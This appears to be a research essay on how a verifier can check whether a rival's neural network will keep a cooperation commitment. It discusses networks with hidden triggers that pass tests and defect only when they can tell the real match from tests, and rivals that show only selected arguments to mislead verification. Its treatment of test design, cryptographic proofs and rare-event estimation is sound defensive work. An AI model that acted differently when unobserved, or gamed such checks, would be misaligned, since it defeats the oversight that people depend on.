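The theorem has a limit that may help verifiers. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter a rival only if the rival's program can't tell match inputs from test inputs. Such a program can't save its defections for the match, so any change in its behavior there will also tend to appear in the tests.

This has an exact form. Treat the network as a detector, so that defecting means "this is the match" and cooperating means "this is a test". If it receives tests and matches equally often, the share of correct guesses is

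> (1 + defection rate in the match − defection rate in the test) / 2

A network that never defects in tests and always defects in the match distinguishes the two perfectly. If no network the rival could build can correctly tell whether it is in a test or the match more than 51% of the time, the defection rate in the match can exceed the rate in tests by at most two percentage points. The distributions of test and match inputs may differ in many ways, as long as the rival's network can't use the differences.

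A certificate of "below 0.1%" in testing supports a claim of "below 0.2%" in the match only if no detector can distinguish tests from real matches with more than 50.05% accuracy. This is far stricter than a finding that models can't *reliably* tell tests from real use. Checking even one detector to that precision takes several million labeled examples, half of them from real matches, and the rival may have a better detector than any the verifier tries.

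A verifier can avoid measuring detectors by choosing the match at random from among the tests. After the rival has handed over its network, the verifier writes 2,996 programs, any of which it would be willing to use in the match. It secretly picks one at random for the match and runs the rival's network on the other 2,995 under identical conditions. It cooperates only if the network cooperates in all of them. To exploit the verifier, the network must defect on exactly one of the 2,996 programs, the one picked for the match. If nothing distinguishes the match from the tests, the chance of this is at most one in 2,996, however the rival designed its network. The guarantee holds even if the rival has read all 2,996 programs in advance, as long as it doesn't know which one the verifier picked.

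This procedure would restore much of what the hidden trigger took away, but it makes heavy demands on the verifier:

- **Secrecy.** The verifier can't announce its final program before the match, which conflicts with the usual assumption in program games that both players disclose their code. It can disclose the full list, but not its choice.
- **Isolation.** The network must have no memory of earlier runs and no way to communicate. If it could count its runs or look up the date, it might work out which one is real.
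- **Identical surroundings.** The stakes, tools, timing and background documents must look the same in every run. That is feasible for a single decision based on a text. It becomes harder in a long interaction, where a network can check whether its earlier actions had real effects.
- **The same network.** The rival must play the match with the network it handed over, as with every other check in advance.

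Recordings of real interactions make convincing test material, but they are fixed, so the network may detect that the other side doesn't respond to its actions or that the events are already over. For routine dealings between AI agents, the verifier can draw both the tests and the match from thousands of similar cases. For a single agreement between two AI developers, the verifier would have to invent 2,995 equally plausible agreements.

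## Evidence from the rival's weights

The checks described so far assume that the rival plays the match with the network it submitted for testing. If the rival can switch networks afterwards, the certificate gives no assurance about how it will play. The weights help because the rival can use them to prove which network produced a given output. They also determine when the network defects, so a verifier that can read them might find a hidden trigger that no test would set off.

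### Tying the certificate to the network that plays

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string that the rival computes from its weights and publishes. Finding different weights that match the same string is infeasible, so the rival can't change its network later without detection. The string need not reveal anything about the weights. The rival can then attach a *zero-knowledge proof* to each output, showing that the committed weights produce it from the given input and revealing nothing else about them. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier compares the commitment with the model's announced identity and then checks a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer.

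With these tools, a rival can get a certificate without showing anyone its weights:

1. The rival publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The verifier draws test inputs at random and sends them to the rival.
3. The rival runs its network on them and returns each output with a proof.
4. In the match, the rival proves that its action came from the same weights.

If the network makes random choices, the two players have to generate the random numbers together. A rival that generated them alone could keep redrawing until the network cooperated.

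*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fraud that this procedure prevents. In "fairwashing", a company uses a biased model for its customers but switches to an unbiased one during an audit. However, the procedure doesn't prevent a network with a hidden trigger from passing every test and then defecting in the match. The rival could prove that the same weights produced the outputs in both the tests and the match.

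If both players know the exact match input before the match, the rival can prove by then that its network cooperates on that input. This proof is only slightly weaker than a deductive proof about the match, because forging it is infeasible rather than impossible. It also doesn't guarantee that the rival will act on the network's output.

### The cost of proving an output

Anchuri and colleagues put the overhead of generating such proofs at at least 1,000 times the original computation. They cite an earlier system, zkLLM, that took about 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Proofs for small models can be slow too. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million. Each input was only 16 tokens long, and the proofs ran on 32 processor threads.

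*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports faster proofs for inputs of 512 tokens. Proof time rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, although some of these figures are interpolated. Committing to the weights took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model, but a rival has to do this only once.

At 130.6 seconds per proof, the 2,995 tests needed for a certificate of "below 0.1%" would take four and a half days on one machine. A match decided by a smoothed program with 1,000 noisy copies would take 36 hours. An important agreement could justify such delays, but the most capable models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and their inputs are often far longer than 512 tokens.

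Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that takes milliseconds because it checks only a small part of the computation. The rival commits to the activation, or output value, of every neuron. The verifier picks a random output neuron, recalculates its activation from the neurons that feed into it, then moves to one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons worked less well because differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers.

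In experiments by Anchuri and colleagues on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method reliably detected when a model had been replaced with one that behaved very differently. A commitment needs a stronger guarantee, because a rival could substitute a model that behaves differently from the original only in the match. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for repeated queries and for providers who face penalties if caught, but a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has neither. The method also reveals some of the network's internal values.

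### Interactive PAC verification

A distrustful verifier can sometimes check a statistical claim with fewer samples than it would need to establish the claim on its own. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies this for claims about what someone has learned from data. An untrusted *prover* proposes a hypothesis and tries to convince the verifier that it is about as accurate as any in some class. The verifier, which has some data of its own, must with high probability accept if the prover is honest and reject a bad hypothesis however the prover cheats.

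Estimating the accuracy of one hypothesis is easy. The hard part is showing that no other hypothesis in the class is much better, and here the prover can help by pointing out where to look. Suppose that a rival's network cooperates with some programs and defects against others, and that the verifier wonders whether program length explains the difference. The hypotheses are rules of the form "it cooperates with programs shorter than L characters and defects against the rest". The prover claims that every such rule is wrong at least 10% of the time, and supports this with two facts:

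- In 10% of cases, the program has fewer than 1,000 characters and the network defects.
- In another 10%, the program has more than 5,000 characters and the network cooperates.

The rule is wrong about the first group if L is 1,000 or more, and about the second if L is smaller. The verifier therefore only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups, instead of testing every possible L. This saves little work for such simple rules, but it can save a lot for more complicated ones.

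Goldwasser and colleagues found one class of hypotheses for which verification needs far fewer samples than learning, even if the prover sends only one message. For another broad class, the prover has to request labels for inputs it chooses, but the verifier needs only random examples. For a third class, verification needs almost as many samples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops more general tools and applies them to further classes of yes-or-no functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) distinguishes protocols that work for any distribution of inputs from those that work for one fixed distribution. A verifier that chooses its own test distribution needs only the second kind.

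These savings don't extend to the claim that matters most for a commitment, that one particular network rarely defects. A dishonest rival can send the same messages it would send if its network never defected. A verifier that sees only outputs can expose this only by testing an input on which the network defects, so it still needs about 3/d tests. The rival could prove all the test results with a single short cryptographic proof, but that would reduce the verifier's computation, not the number of tests. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that most work of this kind checks whether someone ran a particular learning algorithm correctly, not how well a given opaque model performs.

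### Estimating the probability of a rare output

To certify a lower defection rate without a proportional increase in testing, the verifier has to use the weights. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways of doing so. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model would predict next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They determined these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no case of the model predicting the chosen token.

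Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Suppose a network defects only if two particular words appear in an input, and each appears independently with a probability of one in 1,000. A random input then has a one in a million chance of triggering a defection. The verifier can instead draw inputs in which each word appears half the time. A quarter of these trigger a defection, and each one that does is weighted by (1/1,000)² / (1/2)², or four in a million, because it is that much rarer under the original distribution. The average is therefore a quarter of four in a million, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. Wu and Hilton used the network's weights to work out which words made the rare output more likely.

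Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton's example is a program that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a scrambled 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a given string is infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Their third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal state just before the output for many random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded states give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It estimates the probability of the rare output from the share of these artificial states that would produce it.

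Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a formula that penalizes underestimates more heavily. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

> p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits a verifier for which being exploited is worse than rejecting a good network. Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. A fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution to the model's outputs, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

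These scores make all the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a verifier wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero, which would make a dangerous network look perfect. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through the model's possible internal states in stages, getting closer to the rare output at each stage. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. It did better than QLD when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but QLD often did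 better when underestimates were penalized much more.

None of these methods gives an upper bound with a stated confidence, so none produces a certificate. They also estimate the probability of a single token, but a decision to defect may follow a long chain of reasoning. To detect deceptive models, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to include anything the model might encounter in use. A trigger consisting of one text among 10⁴⁷ would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under such a distribution, and their experiments tested probabilities only down to 10⁻⁹.

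### Heuristic arguments

QLD is a simple case of a more general idea, which is to estimate quantities by reasoning about them, as in a proof, but without requiring certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the *presumption of independence*, under which the best guess for the probability of two events both happening is the product of their probabilities if nothing is known about how they are related.

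Suppose a network defects only when two internal detectors are both active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated defection rate is one input in a million. A verifier can reach this estimate after a few thousand runs, without seeing a defection. But if it then finds from the weights that both detectors respond to the same phrase, it should raise the estimate to one input in 1,000, because the detectors will be active together.

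Christiano and colleagues illustrate the same risk with prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. The presumption of independence therefore gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. For large N, the best current estimate is about 30% higher. The presumption gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even.

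Christiano and colleagues propose looking for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a precisely stated quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It always gives an answer and revises it as more arguments arrive, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

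### Choosing which arguments to show

A valid proof remains valid whatever anyone discovers later, but a heuristic estimate can change completely. Christiano and colleagues also expect that even a good estimator will sometimes become less accurate after receiving a valid argument. This gives a rival an opportunity. Suppose that the two detectors respond to the same phrase, and that another part of the network prevents 99% of the resulting defections. The estimate then depends on what the rival discloses:

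| Arguments shown | Estimated defection rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The detectors respond to the same phrase | 1 in 1,000 |
| Another part prevents 99% of defections | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Both | 1 in 100,000 |

If the last figure is correct, a rival that mentions only the safeguard makes its network look 1,000 times safer than it is without saying anything false. A verifier with the weights can search for the missing argument, but it may not know where to look, and the rival may have trained the network to make the search difficult. Heuristic arguments are therefore much weaker evidence when the rival supplies them than when the verifier finds them itself.

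Critics have also doubted that a single formalism can combine statistics with logic. They argue that the prime number examples show only that simple statistical models often make good guesses in mathematics, as they do elsewhere, and that such guesses never turn into proofs. One mathematician made this criticism after several months at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues developed the idea. He later withdrew part of it because of the principle that very surprising behavior in a program must have a reason. For example, a program might always output zero because part of it tests a mathematical conjecture that is true, while the rest behaves as if at random. Explaining this output would require both a proof and a statistical estimate. He still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, because some reasons are unprovable and others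 are hidden by cryptography.

### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims for what it calls *mechanistic* estimates. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, such an estimate never assumes that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Random testing does assume this, so it can miss a hidden trigger. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

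Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, confirmed this for one simple type of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. They gave the networks random weights and estimated the average output over normally distributed inputs without running the networks. Their method describes the inputs by their averages, how strongly they vary together and measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution. It then uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes these numbers.

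Most of their experiments used networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, their best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would do better again in wider networks.

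The method did especially well on rare events. For a network with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs would usually find no examples of such an event. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to almost one in 57 million.

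A verifier can't yet use this method on a rival's network, because it depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular combinations of neurons can matter far more than they would by chance, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method would need "advice" about which ones to track. The networks with four hidden layers also had only about 330,000 weights. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a later contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest also uses random networks, and its host, AIcrowd, calls the extension to trained networks "remarkably hard".

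Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, writes in *returning to arc* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple math problems by running it, but can't predict the rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers.

### Hidden behavior and the training process

A hostile rival's network is harder to verify than an ordinary trained network because its developer may have deliberately hidden a deviation from the commitment. Under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, a developer can hide some behaviors so that no efficient method could find them, even with access to all the weights.

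ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimates for trained or deliberately deceptive networks will require access to the process that produced them. A developer can monitor its own training runs, but in a commitment between rivals, the verifier would need access to the other side's training run, a much larger concession than handing over the finished weights.

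Cryptography might reduce that concession. *zkLLMPoT* is designed for *proofs of training*, which let a developer prove how it trained a network without disclosing the weights. Its reported times are for inputs of 512 tokens, but developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so a rival could realistically prove only a small sample of the training steps this way. Even a complete proof would show only that the rival followed a particular procedure with particular data. The verifier would still have to check that the data contained no examples teaching the network to defect.

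## Mutual conditions when belief replaces proof

A verifier can learn something about how its rival will act from tests, smoothing and evidence from the weights, but none of these gets cooperation started when each player is waiting for assurance about the other. Two FairBots solve this problem through Löb's theorem, because each looks for a proof. For neural networks, the natural substitute for proof is *threshold belief*, where a player treats a statement as established if it assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold p, such as 0.9. Löb's argument fails under this substitution. Payor's lemma, a related result, still holds, but the cooperation rule built on it has a serious flaw.

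### Where Löb's argument breaks

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three properties of provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out. With □ and ⊢ as before, they are:

1. If ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x.
2. ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y).
3. ⊢ □x → □□x.

The second property states that proofs of "if x, then y" and of x together give a proof of y. Now let □x mean that x has a probability above p. If y is false, then either x is false or "if x, then y" is false. Each of these has a probability below 1 − p, so

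> P(y) > 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

With p = 0.9, a player that believes both x and "if x, then y" can conclude only that y has a probability above 0.8. Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases, x is true in 91 of them, and y is true in 82 of those 91 and in no others. Then x has a probability of 0.91, and so does "if x, then y", which is false in only nine cases. But y has a probability of 0.82, so the player believes both premises and not y. Demski (2023) derives the bound in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* and notes that repeated steps keep weakening the belief. One more implication believed at 0.9 lowers the guarantee to 0.7.

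This loss stops Löb's proof at its second step. The first step shows that belief in the self-referential sentence Ψ would lead to belief in C, the statement that both programs cooperate. The second step requires that the players cooperate if they believe C. With p = 0.9, the first step yields only a belief in C above 0.8, but the players act only on beliefs above 0.9. Lowering their threshold to 0.8 doesn't help, because the first step then yields only a belief above 0.6.

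A commenter on *Probabilistic Löb theorem* points out that some coherent probabilities violate the theorem, so a different proof can't rescue it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had announced the theory behind these probabilities in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The theory, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences that mention probabilities. Its *reflection principle* states that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does.

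A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails for the sentence "0 = 1", which has probability 0. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that this probability is not above 0.9, the threshold for belief. It is therefore certain of "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. The theorem would then make it believe that 0 = 1, which it doesn't. Demski counts this failure as an advantage in one respect, since such an agent can trust its own beliefs without having to believe everything.

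### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation, which Critch (2023) published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*:

> If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads □x → x as a statement of trustworthiness: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma then states that if verified trustworthiness is provably enough to make everyone cooperate, everyone cooperates. The proof has six lines:

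1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first and second properties.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first property.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the third property. Critch estimates that a cooperation proof based on Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines, including the proof of the theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) finds that Payor's version needs two levels of players imagining each other, while Löb's needs four.

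The new condition changes what the programs do only when belief replaces proof. When □ means provability, □(□x → x) holds exactly when □x does, by Löb's theorem, so a program that checks the first cooperates in the same cases as one that checks the second. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) likewise finds that Payor's condition gives the original FairBot.

### The version for beliefs

Demski noticed that line 2 uses the second property only in a special case. The statement "□x → x" is true whenever x is, so it is at least as probable as x. If x has a probability above 0.9, so does "□x → x", and nothing is lost in the step. He therefore needs only two assumptions:

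- If ⊢ x, then ⊢ P(x) = 1.
- If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ P(x) ≤ P(y).

The second, which Demski calls *weak distributivity*, means that when "if x, then y" is provable and belief in x is above p, belief in y is also above p. With it, the six lines hold for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, applied the result to groups whose members have different thresholds. Suppose three players have thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Let t be the highest of these, 0.95, and let E be "all three cooperate". Each player follows this rule:

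> Cooperate if the statement "if P(E) > t, then E" has a probability above your own threshold.

If that statement's probability is above 0.95, it exceeds all three thresholds and everyone cooperates. This implication is the assumption of Payor's lemma, with E in place of x and t as the threshold, so E is provable. The same argument works for any number of players. They all have to know the highest threshold, since it appears in the rule, but each can apply its own threshold when deciding.

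The only evidence the theorem requires is a proof that everyone follows the rule. It then gives E a probability of 1, so a group with thresholds of 0.5 does exactly the same as one with thresholds of 0.99. Kumar describes the result as cooperation once the evidence exceeds every member's threshold, which suggests that the thresholds matter more than they do.

### Whether the assumptions are consistent

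Demski was unsure whether any reasonable theory could satisfy his two assumptions. They are consistent on their own, since assigning every sentence a probability of 1 satisfies both. But a reasonable theory must also give disprovable sentences a probability of 0 and satisfy P(x) + P(y) = P(x and y) + P(x or y). He worried that, with these requirements added, sentences about their own probability, such as "this sentence has a probability below 0.5", might produce a contradiction.

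Kumar claimed that the 2013 theory meets the requirements. He argued that if x is provable, it has probability 1, so by the reflection principle the system assigns probability 1 to the statement "P(x) is above p". Assuming that every statement with probability 1 is provable, he concluded that this statement is provable.

In a comment, Demski offered the sentence L, which states that its own probability is below 1, as a counterexample to that last assumption. If L's probability were below 1, the system would be certain of this by the reflection principle. But this is what L states, so L would have a probability of 1, which is a contradiction. L must therefore have a probability of 1, which makes it false, so a sound system can't prove it. In October 2024, Kumar added a note calling the framing of his post "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, though he stood by some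 of its core intuitions.

A theory from outside this debate fits Demski's assumptions better. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) presents a system called RKf, whose probabilities also apply to sentences about probability. Demski's first assumption is one of its rules, and the second follows from its axioms, as do his two additional requirements. Cieśliński and colleagues proved that RKf is consistent by giving an interpretation in ordinary arithmetic that makes all its theorems true. They don't discuss Payor's lemma, but RKf has everything the six-line proof needs. However, the interpretation gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, so it reveals little about how an uncertain agent should assign values in between.

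RKf also has no room for the third property that Löb's proof needs. Its counterpart for certainty would be the axiom "if P(x) = 1, then P(P(x) = 1) = 1". Cieśliński and colleagues use a sentence equivalent to L to show that adding this axiom leads to a contradiction:

1. RKf proves that if P(L) = 1, then L is false, and so it is certain of this.
2. If P(L) were 1, the new axiom would make the system certain that P(L) = 1, and therefore certain that L is false. L can't have probabilities of both 1 and 0, so P(L) is below 1.
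3. This is what L states, so the system has proved L, and P(L) = 1. That contradicts step 2.

Other principles about knowing one's own beliefs fail in RKf in much the same way. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* avoids the contradiction by stating such principles with a separate symbol for truth.

Demski returned to the comparison in November 2025, reading Löb's theorem as making trust in one's belief about x equivalent to believing x. That can't hold for probabilities, because people can be confident in their judgment of x while thinking x unlikely. He also considered Löb-based cooperation fragile, since it can depend on whether the players reason in Peano Arithmetic or a slightly stronger system, even if they are confident that both are sound. Payor's lemma looked more promising to him, but he had not yet found a general decision procedure for the probabilistic case. *Payor's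 Lemma*, an entry on the LessWrong forum last edited in May 2026, still qualifies the benefits for cooperation under uncertainty with "if it works out". RKf largely resolves the worry about consistency, but it does not settle whether the lemma leads to a good rule for cooperating.

### Unreliable agents

A neural network may usually follow a rule but occasionally fail to. A commenter on Kumar's post considered three players who each cooperate only with some probability once their condition is met. If each probability is above 2/3, each player fails with a probability below 1/3. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the three, which is below 1, so there is some chance that all three cooperate. This is the *union bound*. For probabilities x, y and z, it gives

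> P(all three cooperate) ≥ 1 − (1 − x) − (1 − y) − (1 − z) = x + y + z − 2

The bound allows for the worst case, in which no two players ever fail at the same time. If their failures are independent, the result is better:

| Each player cooperates with probability | All three, worst case | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
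| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Larger groups need more reliable members. With ten players, the worst-case bound is above zero only if each cooperates more than 90% of the time.

The commenter fit this into Payor's lemma by replacing E in the rule with "P(E) > w", where w is no higher than the bound. Three players that are each more than 90% reliable can use w = 0.7, and the lemma then proves "P(E) > 0.7" instead of E.

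Demski replied that this conclusion is much weaker, in kind as well as in degree. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the players cooperate, they do, because Peano Arithmetic is reliable on such questions. A proof that their cooperation has a probability above 0.7 only shows what the agents must estimate, and their estimates may be poor. The randomized program that Critch and colleagues described has a firmer guarantee, because its proof concerns the opponent's actual random choices.

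### Why the belief rule accepts defectors

When players rely on proofs, one that uses Payor's condition cannot be exploited. A comment on Critch's post shows this for a player that cooperates only if it can prove "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Whenever this player cooperates, the system can also prove that its opponent cooperates. But the argument relies on the third property and the full second property, neither of which holds for threshold belief.

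Another commenter raised the related concern that a player might cooperate merely because it had proved that E has no proof, since "If □E, then E" is automatically true when □E is false. This can't happen with proofs, because Peano Arithmetic can't prove that any statement has no proof.

Beliefs have no such protection, a problem that neither Demski's nor Kumar's post addresses. Suppose the rival submits DefectBot. The verifier can prove that E is false, so E has a probability of 0, which is not above t. "If P(E) > t, then E" is therefore provable and has a probability of 1. That exceeds any threshold, so the verifier cooperates under the rule and gets a payoff of 0.

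The flaw extends to rivals whose behavior is uncertain. Suppose that the verifier's beliefs obey the reflection principle of the 2013 theory, and that every threshold is 0.9:

- If the verifier gives E a probability of 0.3, it is certain that P(E) is not above 0.9. The statement "if P(E) > 0.9, then E" is then certain too, so the verifier cooperates.
- If the verifier gives E a probability of 0.95, it is certain that P(E) is above 0.9. The statement is then exactly as probable as E, at 0.95, so the verifier cooperates.

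The same reasoning covers every probability except exactly 0.9. The rule looks conditional, but in practice it makes the verifier a CooperateBot.

Repairing the rule by also requiring the player to believe E reduces it to "cooperate if P(E) > t", because anyone who believes E already believes "□E → E" (line 2 of Payor's proof). This is FairBot's rule with belief in place of proof. Two players that follow it will cooperate if both are confident of mutual cooperation and defect if both doubt it. Either outcome is stable, since it confirms the beliefs that led to it. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection for proofs, but nothing rules it out for beliefs. A rule of defecting only against opponents who seem almost certain to defect has the same two outcomes, since two players that follow it may each be almost certain that the other will defect.

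Something else has to lead the players to cooperate. Grounded FairBot does this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability. Test results might have the same effect.

### Where test results enter

Payor's lemma starts from a proof that every player follows the rule. The code of a program a few lines long is enough to prove this, but for a trained network, tests can only estimate how often it does. The version that allows for unreliable agents has the same difficulty, because it needs a proof that the network cooperates with at least the stated probability.

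The estimate can't simply take the place of the proof. Line 5 of the lemma uses the first property, which applies only to statements that the system has proved. Extending Demski's argument shows what remains. Let R be "both players follow the rule in this match", and let □ mean that both players assign a probability above t:

1. ⊢ R → (□(□E → E) → E), which is what following the rule means.
2. ⊢ □E → □(□E → E), as in Payor's proof.
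3. ⊢ R → (□E → E), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ □R → □(□E → E), from line 3 by weak distributivity.
5. ⊢ (R and □R) → E, from lines 1 and 4.

The players therefore cooperate if they follow the rule and both believe above the threshold that they do. If t is 0.9 and the tests justify only 85% confidence in R, the argument gives no assurance of cooperation. Above the threshold, any remaining doubt carries over to the conclusion. If the verifier gives R a probability of 0.97 and is certain that □R holds, E has a probability of at least 0.97. If it is only 95% sure of □R, the bound falls to 0.97 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.92. Publishing the test results reduces doubt about □R, because each player then knows what evidence the other has, as it would with a proof.

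Getting a probability for R from tests takes further assumptions, because a certificate of "below 0.1%" describes a test distribution, while R concerns one match. Choosing the match at random from among 2,996 programs narrows this gap. If exploitation is limited to one in 2,996 and the verifier expected half of all rivals to pass, it would expect at most one in 1,498 of the passing rivals to defect.

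Almost any beliefs satisfy the condition in Kumar's rule, so following the rule amounts to cooperating in the match. The tests measure that cooperation directly, so even a good estimate of R adds little, and the lemma adds nothing.

Tests are more useful if passing them is the condition for cooperation. Two developers could train their networks to cooperate when they receive a signed report that both networks reliably cooperate on receiving such a report. A tester would show each network many sample reports, count how often it cooperates, and issue a real report only if both pass. Neither network has to run or analyze the other, which avoids an endless regress, and DefectBot never gets a report because it fails the tests. If each network cooperates with a probability of at least 0.99 when it receives the real report, both cooperate with a probability of at least 0.98. But a rival's network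 that can distinguish the real report from the samples can pass every test, then defect in the match and get a payoff of 3.

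## Running or predicting the rival's program

A verifier that can run the rival's program can give it the actual match input, which is the verifier's own code, and copy the result. It then doesn't need test inputs that resemble the match. This works if only one player does it, but two programs that run each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program called Grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the rival. Otherwise it runs the rival's program and copies the resulting move.

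### Two copies of Grounded FairBot

Suppose that two copies meet and ε is 0.05. The first program reaches its decision as follows:

1. It makes a draw, and one time in 20 it cooperates immediately.
2. Otherwise it runs the second program, with its own code as the input.
3. The simulated second program makes its own draw. Unless it cooperates immediately, it runs the first program, which makes another draw, and so on.
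4. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program that ran it copies this, and so does each program above it, until the first program cooperates in the match.

The second program goes through the same steps with its own draws, so both always cooperate. A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 here, or 1/ε runs counting the program in the match. About one chain in 170 reaches 100 simulations. The players can use different values of ε, and one of them can use zero.

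Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the actual match to the last. The program uses a random draw instead of Löb's theorem to get cooperation started, and it requires no proof. The rival's program can be as hard to interpret as a large neural network, as long as it can be run.

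Like FairBot, Grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld doubted that this is always a mistake. A rival might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation.

### A sample of size one

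Grounded FairBot bases its decision on at most one run of the rival's program. As a statistical certificate, a single run without a defection shows only that the defection rate is below 95%, with 95% confidence. But the run uses the same input as in the match, so a network that defects only on the verifier's exact text would also defect in the simulation, unless it could tell the simulation from the match.

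A single run is enough to deter defection if ε is not too large. A rival that always cooperates gets R. One that always defects gets T with probability ε and P otherwise. Cooperation is at least as good if

> εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R, so ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

With the payoffs used here, the limit is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

Defecting only occasionally doesn't help the rival. If it defects with probability d, it gains d points on average from its own defections. The verifier's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)d, and the rival loses 2 points each time. With ε = 0.05, a rival that defects 10% of the time gains 0.10 points and loses 0.19 on average.

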